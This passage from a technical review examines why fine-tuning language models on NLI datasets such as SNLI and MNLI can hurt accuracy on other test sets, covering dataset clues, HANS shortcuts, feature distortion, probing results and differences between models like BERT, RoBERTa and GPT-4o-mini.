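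Models that see both sentences may still use the clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. They then tested three pre-BERT networks that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap was slightly larger on the matched half of MNLI, at 87.6% against 64.1%. Reliance on the clues would produce such a gap, but ambiguous and mislabelled pairs probably also end up in the hard part, which would widen it.

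The clues a model learns from SNLI are less useful on ANLI, whose writers had to keep trying until they fooled a model. Nie and colleagues report that RoBERTa, trained only on ANLI, scored 43.3% on round 2 with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. Both scores are above the 33% expected from guessing, so ANLI has some clues of its own, but adding the premise raised the score by less than one percentage point.

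### Testing a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task as complex as NLI no simple feature should predict the label by itself, because the meaning of a word depends on everything around it. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They propose a statistical test for such correlations:

*z* = (*p* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*)

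Here *n* is the number of hypotheses that contain the word, *p* is the share of them with a given label, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. Suppose a word occurs in 300 hypotheses, 60% of them are contradictions, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is one third. The numerator is 0.267 and the denominator is √(0.222/300), or 0.0272, so *z* is about 9.8. For a word chosen in advance, *z* would exceed 3 by chance only about once in 740 cases.

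The statistic measures how certain the bias is rather than how strong it is. If the word occurred in only 12 hypotheses, the same 60% would give a *z* of about 2. A word that occurs in 20,000 hypotheses gets a *z* of 5 when just 35% of them are contradictions, although knowing this would give a model almost no advantage. Gardner and colleagues likewise conclude that realistic datasets move further from their ideal as they grow.

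Rare words can score highly on the test by chance. In Poliak's counts, "nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, which gives a *z* of 10.2. "Opposing" occurs only five times, always in entailments, and still gets 3.2. If labels were random, one in 81 words that occur five times would have the same label each time, and a large vocabulary contains many words that rare. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this problem by adding 100 to the count for every word and label before measuring the association. "Opposing" would then have 105 entailments out of 305, or 34%, close to the third expected by chance.

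Some of these correlations may also not be spurious. General statements follow from specific ones more often than the reverse, so "animal" should be somewhat more common in entailments wherever the data comes from. Gururangan and colleagues similarly warn that removing the easy examples could stop a model from learning that a dog is an animal. A large *z* shows that a word predicts the label in one dataset and is useful for finding candidates for filtering, but only data from elsewhere can show whether the word will mislead a model there.

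### Shortcuts that use both sentences

A model can also take shortcuts that involve the premise, such as the three rules that HANS targets. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, who built HANS, searched the MNLI training data for pairs that fit each rule and counted how often the rule gave the right answer (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019).

| Rule | A pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs that support it | MNLI pairs that contradict it |
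|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row includes the rows below it, because a complete phrase from the premise is also an unbroken stretch of its words, and a hypothesis copied from such a stretch contains only words from the premise. The lexical overlap rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. A model that always followed it would get 261 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs wrong, less than 0.1%, so training does little to correct it. Even those 261 pairs are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" → "I care". A model could handle these with a second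 shortcut that treats every such pair as a contradiction.

HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of which break the rules. McCoy and colleagues generated all the pairs from templates and chose vocabulary that kept every sentence plausible, so a model can't simply reject odd hypotheses. They trained BERT and three older networks on MNLI. All four did well on MNLI's test data and almost perfectly on the HANS pairs that fit the rules. On the pairs that break the rules, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

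BERT did somewhat better than the others, but unevenly. Given sentences such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected the inference that the doctor resigned 49% of the time, but never the inference that the lawyer danced. It also scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" → "The lawyer called the judge".

McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT fails because it can't tell subjects from objects, since it does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires that distinction. They also found that adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe. BERT apparently had the necessary grammar, but too little in MNLI required it. Chance also plays a part. When McCoy and colleagues later trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, accuracy on the swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

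Larger models learn more readily to avoid shortcuts. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports that, among several encoders fine-tuned on MNLI, BERT-base averaged 54.0% on HANS, while RoBERTa-large, with about three times as many parameters, averaged 80.0%. It also reports that longer fine-tuning helps, and cites earlier evidence that models take longer to learn from MNLI's few counterexamples to these shortcuts.

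Even a model that does well on HANS may fall back on a shortcut when its confidence is low. Bhargava and colleagues took the MNLI training pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were least confident and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 11.9 points on entailments and fell by 8.4 on contradictions, and BERT's changed in the same directions by larger amounts. They suggest that the models could no longer detect subtler patterns and relied on the remaining word overlap. But the inserted characters also reduce that overlap, which should make a model relying on it less likely to predict "entailment". Perhaps the characters hid the conflicting words, and the models predicted "entailment" because they no longer detected a contradiction.

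### How one shortcut moves two scores

A shortcut can raise accuracy on one dataset and lower it on another. Suppose a model labels 85% of pairs correctly everywhere, and fine-tuning then teaches it to follow a cue that appears in 40% of pairs. The cue gives the right label 95% of the time in the training distribution but only 60% of the time elsewhere. If the model's accuracy on the other 60% of pairs stays at 85%, its overall accuracy rises to 89% in the training distribution and falls to 75% elsewhere.

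- In-distribution accuracy: 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 95 = 89%
- Out-of-distribution accuracy: 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75%

The model gains 4 points on data like its training data and loses 10 elsewhere. In general, if a model with accuracy *a* starts following a cue that appears in a share *c* of pairs and is right with frequency *q*, its accuracy changes by *c*(*q* − *a*). Accuracy therefore rises if the cue is more accurate than the model and falls if it is less accurate.

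Shortcuts therefore do less harm to a weak model. If its accuracy started at 55%, the same cue would add 16 points in-distribution and 2 points out-of-distribution. This fits the results for the weaker OPT and Llama models, whose accuracy on new data mostly held steady or improved after fine-tuning.

Shortcuts probably don't account for all of GPT-4o-mini's improvement on SNLI, from 85.0% to 92.5%. If the untuned model was equally accurate on pairs with and without the cue, the formula implies that even a cue that was always right would have to appear in half of all pairs to produce that gain. Many small cues together might cover half of SNLI, but they aren't always right.

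### Labelling habits

That source could be the way labellers treat borderline cases. In MNLI, the premise "i live in Carrollton" and the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" are labelled neutral, presumably because the speaker might live in a flat. INLI's labels require less evidence for entailment. In one pair, whispers about Mrs. Lopez's littering are enough to entail that her neighbours dislike the neglect. A model that learned MNLI's stricter standard would label this pair neutral, which is an error under INLI's labels.

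Researchers sometimes set the boundaries between labels themselves. For JOCI, one of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues studied, workers rated how likely a hypothesis was on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Poliak and colleagues converted ratings of 1 to contradiction, 5 to entailment and everything between to neutral. If they had counted 4 as entailment, many labels would have changed even though the sentences and the workers' ratings stayed the same.

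Neutral and contradiction are also hard to tell apart. McCoy and colleagues merged them into one label in HANS because they often couldn't decide which applied. Given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because both can be true, or a contradiction, because a listener would normally assume that the actor didn't help the judge.

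People labelling the same dataset also disagree. All five labellers chose the same label for only 58% of the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues checked, so a different five might have given some pairs a different official label. Stacey and colleagues call NLI labelling highly subjective and say the "annotation errors" they found are labels that differ from one author's judgement. One MNLI pair is labelled as an entailment even though its hypothesis attributes a figure to a report that the premise never mentions. All 100 of McCoy's BERT models gave the pair a different label, and McCoy and colleagues think the MNLI label may be wrong.

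Disagreement of this kind can produce the same pattern of scores as a shortcut. Suppose 15% of the pairs in each of two datasets are borderline, and the two sets of labellers always settle them in opposite ways. An untuned model that follows neither habit gets half of these pairs right. After learning the first dataset's habit, it gets them all right there and all wrong on the second. Its accuracy rises by 7.5 points on the first dataset and falls by 7.5 on the second, although its ability to interpret the sentences hasn't changed.

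Stacey and colleagues' SNLI-trained and MNLI-trained versions of GPT-4o-mini offer a partial test. These are the test sets on which the two differ most.

| Test set | Untuned | Trained on SNLI | Trained on MNLI | MNLI version minus SNLI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 84.62 | 72.55 | 85.58 | +13.03 |
| INLI-NLI | 87.30 | 80.21 | 86.05 | +5.84 |
| WANLI | 64.88 | 60.62 | 65.54 | +4.92 |
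| COPA-NLI | 63.60 | 56.20 | 50.08 | −6.12 |
| INLI-I | 60.80 | 61.42 | 47.10 | −14.32 |

The two INLI rows are the most informative. The MNLI version is 14 points worse on implied entailments but 6 points better on everything else, so, like fine-tuned Gemini, it probably just needs more explicit support before it predicts "entailment". The same strictness might help on SciTail, where the only other label is neutral. The WANLI result also fits this explanation, but it would fit any explanation, because WANLI's pairs imitate MNLI's.

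Strictness can't explain everything, however. SNLI training hurt GPT-4o-mini on SciTail but hardly changed its score on INLI-I, where the right answer to every item is "entailment". That score should have risen if training had made the model too quick to answer "entailment", and fallen if training had made it too strict. Unless the change in answer format happened to cancel the effect, SNLI training must have done something besides shifting the model's threshold for answering "entailment".

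SNLI's labels also don't affect every model in the same way. Stacey and colleagues' SNLI-trained version of Command R scored 85.84% on SciTail, as high as the MNLI-trained GPT-4o-mini. Labelling habits in the data may be necessary for GPT-4o-mini's loss on SciTail, but they aren't enough to cause it on their own.

A developer could use the answer probabilities that OpenAI provides for GPT-4o-mini to test directly whether the fine-tuned model had only learned a different labelling habit or was following misleading clues. The test would use a few labelled examples from SciTail to adjust the probability at which an answer counts as "entailment". A new threshold would restore most of the lost accuracy if only the labelling habit had changed, because the model would still rank the pairs correctly from least to best supported. Misleading clues would make the ranking itself worse, which no threshold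 could fix.

### Do shortcuts explain the losses of recent models?

The evidence that NLI datasets contain clues is very strong, and the HANS results are strong evidence that BERT and older networks used shortcuts. It is reasonable to infer from these older models that shortcuts also caused the losses in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, since the training data is the same, but the inference is uncertain. RoBERTa-large already did much better than BERT-base on HANS, and current models are good at the task before fine-tuning begins. They may need shortcuts less, although the arithmetic above implies that they would also lose more by adopting them.

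Overall accuracy can't show whether a model learned shortcuts, because it doesn't identify the pairs on which fine-tuning changed the model's answer. Stacey and colleagues report that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini gets 97.5% of the easy SNLI test pairs right and 68.0% of the hard ones. But a pair can be hard because it needs careful reasoning or because its label is doubtful, so the gap is weak evidence about shortcuts.

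A better test would take pairs from ANLI or SciTail whose wording points to the wrong label, such as entailments that contain "nobody" or "because", and compare the model's answers to them before and after fine-tuning. The new errors should be concentrated on these pairs if shortcuts caused the loss, and on pairs that human labellers disagree on if labelling habits caused it. Removing the premise would be a further check, because a model that has learned SNLI's clues should still answer confidently without it.

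Recent evidence from another task makes the shortcut explanation more plausible. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for a described patient. Some training cases included an early suggestion that added no clinical evidence and was right 70% of the time. The model scored 65.8% on new cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a wrong one.

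In training, the suggestion was slightly more accurate than the model's eventual judgement of the clinical evidence alone, so following it was a way to score better. The result doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the weakness, because all the models in this comparison had been fine-tuned, and an untuned Llama might also follow a confident suggestion.

Gao and colleagues' other experiment isolates the effect of training data more cleanly. They gave the model 200 sums with two inputs, in which the answer could always be found either by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second, so the data favoured neither rule. They then tested it on sums where the rules disagree, such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time and the second 34.7%. A modern language model can therefore fit its training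 data while learning a rule that the developer didn't intend. But SNLI, unlike this data, contains many pairs on which its clues fail, and GPT-4o-mini could already do NLI before being fine-tuned on it.

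## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Fine-tuning might overwrite the internal representations that a model's earlier abilities depend on, or it might leave them intact and change only how the final layer turns them into labels. A developer would need much less data to correct a badly fitted final layer than to rebuild a lost ability.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that fine-tuning breaks the match between a model's representations, or features, and its head. They derive this from a model with only two layers:

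*f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*Bx*

The input *x* is a list of *d* numbers. The pretrained matrix *B* (unrelated to the *B* in LoRA) turns them into *k* features. The head *v* weights the features to give a prediction. Full fine-tuning trains both *B* and *v*, while linear probing keeps *B* fixed and trains only *v*.

Suppose the right answer for a training input *x* is *y*, so the model's error is *e* = *y* − *v*ᵀ*Bx*. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size *η*, makes two changes:

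- *B* becomes *B* + 2*ηe* *vx*ᵀ
- *v* becomes *v* + 2*ηe* *Bx*

The step changes the features *Bu* of a different input *u* by 2*ηe*(*x*ᵀ*u*)*v*. If *u* is perpendicular to *x*, then *x*ᵀ*u* is zero and the features don't change. An input perpendicular to all the training inputs therefore keeps exactly the features it had after pretraining. But the model applies the same head to every input, and training fits that head to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

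As a small invented example, suppose the input is two numbers and the model has one feature, their sum, so *B* = (1, 1). The right answer is always twice the sum, so the ideal head is *v* = 2. The second number is zero in every training input, and training starts with *v* = 0.

| | Head *v* | *B* | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
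| After linear probing | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| After fine-tuning | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Right answer | | | 2 | 2 |

Linear probing can fit the training data only by setting the head to 2, which is also right for every other input. Fine-tuning can fit the data by raising the head, the first entry of *B* or both. With very small steps, the squares of these two numbers grow at the same rate, so training stops when the head is about 1.25 and the first entry of *B* is about 1.60, whose product is 2. The second entry of *B* doesn't change, so the smaller head makes the prediction for (0, 1) too low. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because the head would be even smaller.

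Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the head starts at zero or at random, the pretrained features are good, and the new data includes directions absent from the training data, then the out-of-distribution error of fine-tuning stays above a positive bound throughout training. The bound is larger when the starting head is further from the ideal one, which is why they propose linear probing before fine-tuning. In this setting, linear probing has lower error out of distribution, but fine-tuning has lower error in distribution unless the pretrained features are perfect, because linear probing can't correct their flaws.

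Kumar and colleagues' experiments, all on images, fit the theory fairly well. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% out-of-distribution, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Linear probing was better on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets. The makers of the two exceptions had tried to replicate the training data closely, and the theory predicts that fine-tuning does little harm on such sets. When the researchers switched to a weaker pretrained model on one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning was also more accurate out-of-distribution, at 71% against 66%.

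The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On the same animal dataset, Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved each image's features. The average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images. The in-distribution features moved farther, as predicted, but the out-of-distribution features still moved 89% as far, whereas in the two-layer model, features in unfamiliar directions don't move at all. A real network shares its weights across all inputs much more than the theory assumes.

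In a later image study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found no trade-off of this kind. They adapted a vision transformer in seven ways, including full fine-tuning and linear probing. They trained it on one type of image from DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches and paintings, and tested it on the other types. Out-of-distribution accuracy closely followed in-distribution accuracy.

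Kumar and colleagues also found their largest OOD gap on DomainNet, where linear probing reached 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. But linear probing was also more accurate in-distribution, at 89.4% to 84.5%, possibly because the training set was small. This result therefore isn't a trade-off either. Without DomainNet, linear probing's average OOD lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

### Does the theory apply to NLI?

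The theory applies most naturally to encoders such as BERT, which need a new, randomly initialised head, and less well to autoregressive models that keep their language-model head. Boglioni and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned OPT and Llama models that generalised well in earlier studies had kept this head, so those results aren't directly comparable with the results of Kumar and colleagues.

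GPT-4o-mini labelled 85% of SNLI pairs correctly before fine-tuning, so it's more like a two-layer model whose head starts close to the ideal value. If *v* starts at 1.8 in the example above, fine-tuning raises it to about 1.85. The prediction for (0, 1) also rises from 1.8 to about 1.85, a little closer to the right answer.

A deeper problem with using the theory to explain GPT-4o-mini's losses is that Kumar and colleagues compare fine-tuning with linear probing, not with the untuned model. In the example, fine-tuning from *v* = 0 improves the prediction for (0, 1) from 0 to 1.25. The model improves less than it could have but, unlike GPT-4o-mini, it doesn't get worse.

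The example produces a real loss only if the training answers are wrong for other data, for instance because they reflect one dataset's labelling habits. Suppose the model starts out perfect, with *v* = 2, and the training data gives 2.4 as the answer for (1, 0). Fine-tuning then raises the prediction for (0, 1) from 2 to 2.08, while linear probing raises it to 2.4. Freezing the features does more damage here because the whole change goes into the head, which applies it to every input. Feature distortion is therefore a good candidate for part of what goes wrong in BERT, but a poor explanation of the losses in GPT-4o-mini.

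### Information that survives in the encoder

Delbari and Pilehvar (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025) tested whether the vector that an encoder passes to its head still distinguishes the labels on data where the head does badly. They fine-tuned the base versions of DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI for five passes, with five seeds each. Then they froze the encoder and, for each test set, fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the encoder's vectors and that set's labels. A probe has the same form as the simplest classifier head, so a high score means that some simple head would have worked on that data.

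Besides HANS, they used SICK, a set of about 10,000 pairs that tests how word meanings combine, and four parts of the Stress Test collection. Three of these parts are MNLI pairs with an irrelevant phrase attached. The negation part adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, the word-overlap part adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and the length part adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The fourth part, which is numerical, comes from algebra problems. Each HANS accuracy below is an average over the pairs that fit the overlap rules and those that break them.

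| Test set | BERT's accuracy | Probe on BERT | Probe with shuffled labels | RoBERTa's accuracy | Probe on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI mismatched | 84.4 | 82.4 | 48.0 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
| SICK | 56.4 | 87.4 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 89.4 |
| HANS | 65.0 | 95.6 | 56.2 | 74.4 | 95.4 |
| Numerical | 42.6 | 97.4 | 51.5 | 59.5 | 98.4 |
| Negation | 56.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| Word overlap | 59.0 | 80.9 | 48.0 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
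| Length | 82.3 | 80.3 | 47.7 | 85.2 | 84.3 |

The contrast is sharpest for DistilBERT, the smallest model. It scored 35.1% on the numerical pairs, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while a probe on the same vectors scored 96.3%. Training on SNLI gave similar results, with BERT scoring 37.8% on the numerical pairs and the probe 96.3%.

A one-dimensional example shows how both scores can be right. Suppose the encoder gives MNLI entailments a value around 2 and other MNLI pairs a value around −2, so the head puts its boundary at zero. If HANS entailments fall around 4 and HANS non-entailments around 2, the head labels every HANS pair an entailment, although a boundary at 3 would separate the two groups. In plots of the real vectors, most HANS pairs similarly lie in the region that MNLI entailments occupy, but the two HANS labels form distinct groups within it.

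Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder has the necessary linguistic knowledge but the head uses it incorrectly. Their explanation, which resembles that of Kumar and colleagues, is that training adjusts the encoder and head together to fit MNLI and does not penalise a mismatch between them on other data.

The probe scores are probably somewhat too high, however. Delbari and Pilehvar say they tested on held-out pairs. If so, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should score about 33% on MNLI, because its three labels are about equally common. Theirs scores 48%, which suggests that they tested the probe on pairs they had also used to fit it. Overfitting of this size can't account for gaps of 30 to 50 points, but could account for part of the smaller gaps.

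Another weakness of the HANS result is that each HANS template has a fixed label, so a probe could score well by recognising the template without any information about whether the inference holds. The same may be true of the numerical pairs, because Delbari and Pilehvar's examples follow recognisable patterns such as replacing "10" with "more than 10". A fairer test would fit the probe on some templates and score it on others.

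The negation and word-overlap sets are more convincing, although their probe scores are lower. Their pairs are ordinary MNLI pairs with one constant phrase added, so the phrase can't reveal the label. BERT lost more than 25 points when the phrase was added, and a new decision boundary recovered nearly all of them. The encoder clearly retained the information, and the phrase seems to have shifted the vectors into the wrong region.

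Information doesn't always survive fine-tuning. When Delbari and Pilehvar fine-tuned BERT to detect duplicate questions and tested it on PAWS, a probe scored only 61.4%, against 57.2% with shuffled labels, so a new classification head could not have fixed the model.

Even where the information survives, a developer can't simply use the probe, because fitting it takes labelled examples from the new data. A three-label probe on a vector of 768 numbers has 2,307 weights, and a developer with enough examples to fit them could also add those examples to the training data. The probes also differ from one test set to the next, and Delbari and Pilehvar don't show that any single boundary works on all of them.

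### A misplaced boundary can still be a shortcut

Delbari and Pilehvar also doubt that word overlap is the main reason BERT fails on HANS. To test this, they removed MNLI pairs until each level of overlap had equal numbers of all three labels, which left 235,000 of the 392,000 training pairs. BERT's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on HANS pairs that break the rules but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on pairs that fit them, so overall accuracy barely changed.

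The same numbers also support the explanation that BERT relies on an overlap shortcut. BERT answered "entailment" for about 83% of HANS pairs before the change and 65% after it, as should happen if the shortcut weakened. But the balanced data didn't make BERT better at telling the two labels apart, so it lost about as many correct entailments as it gained correct non-entailments. The overlap in MNLI seems to push BERT towards "entailment". A head that gives too much weight to overlap has a misplaced boundary and also uses a shortcut, so the two explanations are compatible.

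### Separate solutions with similar accuracy

Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the large differences in HANS accuracy between training runs to the head's random starting weights. They compared a BERT model that scored 67.6% on HANS with one that scored 52.8%, and probes on the two encoders scored 95.5% and 95.0%. However, the similar probe scores don't mean that the runs differ only in their heads.

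Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights of entire models, using the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had trained on MNLI with different seeds. For two models with weights *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>, they built a series of mixtures:

*θ*<sub>α</sub> = *αθ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *α*)*θ*<sub>B</sub>, with *α* between 0 and 1

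They then measured each mixture's loss on MNLI. Two models lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions, if the loss stays low all the way from one to the other. A rise in loss between them is a barrier that separates them.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on the lexical-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Mixtures of models from the same group worked well on MNLI, but mixtures of a good model and a bad one met a barrier, where the MNLI loss rose. The two groups were different kinds of solution, and the barrier between them could be seen in the MNLI loss without any HANS data.

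Neither basin contains generally robust models. Models in the larger basin are sensitive to sentence structure and handle lexical overlap better, but they tend to accept any complete phrase from the premise as an entailment. Models in the smaller basin treat a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. They fail on lexical overlap but often do better on complete phrases. A developer who selected models by their lexical-overlap scores could therefore end up with models that wrongly accept complete phrases as entailments.

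Researchers have long suspected that the shape of a basin matters too. A model in a flat basin keeps a low loss when its weights change slightly, so it might also tolerate a change in the data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this on 50 of McCoy's BERT models. They measured sharpness as the largest increase in loss when every weight *w*<sub>i</sub> may change by at most a small fraction *ρ* of its size:

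*S* = max *L*(*w* + *δ*) − *L*(*w*), with |*δ*<sub>i</sub>| ≤ *ρ*|*w*<sub>i</sub>|

The models' error on the lexical-overlap part of HANS ranged from about 45% to 95%, but sharpness predicted almost none of this variation. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on MNLI or on any of the three parts of HANS. At 0.04, the sharper of two models would have the higher error about 52% of the time. Juneja and colleagues also found that a model's basin predicted its HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did, but the two studies used the same pool of models, so their results aren't independent.

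Andriushchenko and colleagues found that flatter models often did worse out of distribution among image models fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Models fine-tuned with higher learning rates tended to be both flatter and less accurate out of distribution. The researchers attribute this to high learning rates changing the pretrained features more, which fits Kumar's emphasis on preserving those features.

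### How long to train

Longer training seems to help BERT on HANS. McCoy and colleagues trained for three passes through MNLI, and their models averaged 57% on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) followed the same set-up and got 52% over ten runs, with BERT answering "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. Delbari and Pilehvar trained for five passes and got 65%. Other settings may have differed, so this comparison is only suggestive, but Bhargava and colleagues had also found that longer fine-tuning helps.

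One reason is the training loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. Each pair pushes up the score of its correct label with a strength of 1 − *p*. If the model starts with *p* = 0.5 on every pair, the 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the lexical overlap rule have a total push of 1,079, and the 261 exceptions have only about 131. Once the model has learned the rule, *p* might be 0.99 on the supporting pairs and 0.1 on the exceptions. The totals are then about 22 and 235, so most of the push comes from the exceptions. But mislabelled pairs gain influence in the same way, so extra passes over the data also teach the model their errors.

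More training also may not move a model out of a bad solution. Juneja and colleagues tracked models as they trained on detecting duplicate questions, rather than on NLI. Models near the edge of the worse basin sometimes drifted towards the better one, while those near its centre became more settled there.

Stopping fine-tuning early is no more reliable. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which a developer usually can't measure, yet fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.3%. Boglioni and colleagues found that the OOD accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter OPT model varied widely during fine-tuning on NLI, while that of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model did not. Stopping a model like OPT slightly earlier or later could therefore change its OOD accuracy considerably.

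These results don't show how long to train GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on SciTail fell as the training set grew from 5,000 to 20,000 SNLI pairs, but the larger sets meant both more varied examples and more training steps. Eight passes through 5,000 pairs would take as many steps as two passes through 20,000, so comparing them would separate the effect of more varied examples from that of more steps.

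### Learning one form of answer

Fine-tuning also changes the form of a model's answers. Each training example lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to that token's current probability. When the correct answer always begins with one of three labels, the words that might open an explanation are wrong in every example, so training only lowers their scores.

The model should learn the new answer format quickly. If the untuned model begins with an explanation 70% of the time, the first examples produce large updates against doing so, but these updates almost disappear once that share has fallen to 0.1%. A model could therefore learn the format within the first few thousand examples and change little afterwards.

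The model sees only NLI prompts during fine-tuning, so nothing in the training data limits the change to NLI. This would explain why the Llama-2 model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on classification often produced labels when they asked it for summaries. The model may still be able to summarise. A researcher with an open model could test this by supplying the first few words of a summary or an explanation and checking whether the model continues it competently. If it does, fine-tuning has suppressed the opening words but left the ability to write the rest largely intact.

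## How results vary between model families, runs and test sets

Most of the evidence about shortcuts and misplaced boundaries comes from one model, BERT, released in 2018, and one test set, HANS. The accuracy losses were measured in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on other test sets. Whether the BERT findings apply to other models depends on how much robustness differs between models, and on how much any one score varies with the training run or test set.

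### Encoders of different sizes

Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They used two training programs, a standard one from the software company Hugging Face and one they wrote themselves. The table shows eight of the ten models, and its MNLI accuracies come from the standard program. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer.

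| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI | HANS, standard program | HANS, own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
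| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy rises by 15 points on MNLI but hardly at all on HANS. Larger models do much better on HANS, but the number of parameters isn't the only factor. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, probably because it was pretrained on far more text. ALBERT-base beats BERT-medium with about a quarter of the parameters, although it does much more computation than its size suggests because it applies the same weights repeatedly.

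The training program made a surprisingly large difference to HANS scores. BERT-base scored 15 points higher with the researchers' own program than with the other, though its MNLI accuracy was almost the same with both. Other published HANS scores for the same model range from 50.0% to 62.5%. A 10-point difference in HANS scores between two models in separate papers may therefore not be caused by the models.

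### Encoders and commercial models trained on SNLI

Newer encoders also transfer better from SNLI to MNLI. Stacey and colleagues list results from nine earlier robustness methods and the change in accuracy each produced. Subtracting each change from its result gives the accuracy of the ordinary SNLI-trained model on the matched half of MNLI, which was 46% to 53% for LSTMs (recurrent networks that predate BERT), 72% to 74% for BERT, 79% to 80% for RoBERTa and 85% for DeBERTa. GPT-4o-mini scores 87%, about two points above DeBERTa.

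Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on all of the roughly 550,000 SNLI training pairs and three commercial models on 10,000 pairs. The ANLI column below shows the average across ANLI's three rounds.

| Model | SNLI (ID) | ANLI | COPA-NLI | INLI-I | WANLI | Challenge-OOD | Standard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.63 | 33.51 | 51.12 | 47.72 | 56.32 | 42.62 | 76.92 |
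| DeBERTa-base | 92.64 | 35.41 | 50.92 | 36.88 | 57.91 | 41.99 | 76.32 |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.13 | 43.94 | 51.38 | 45.80 | 61.55 | 48.42 | 79.52 |
| Command R | 91.14 | 57.41 | 56.60 | 66.84 | 61.21 | 59.48 | 82.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.47 | 59.82 | 56.20 | 61.42 | 60.62 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.61 | 66.08 | 75.76 | 58.82 | 62.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |

All six models score within two points of each other on SNLI, and DeBERTa-large scores highest. On Challenge-OOD, the encoders score between 42% and 48% and the commercial models between 59% and 66%. The Standard-OOD scores are much closer. DeBERTa-large is level with GPT-4o-mini there, and scores slightly higher on SciTail, WANLI and both halves of MNLI.

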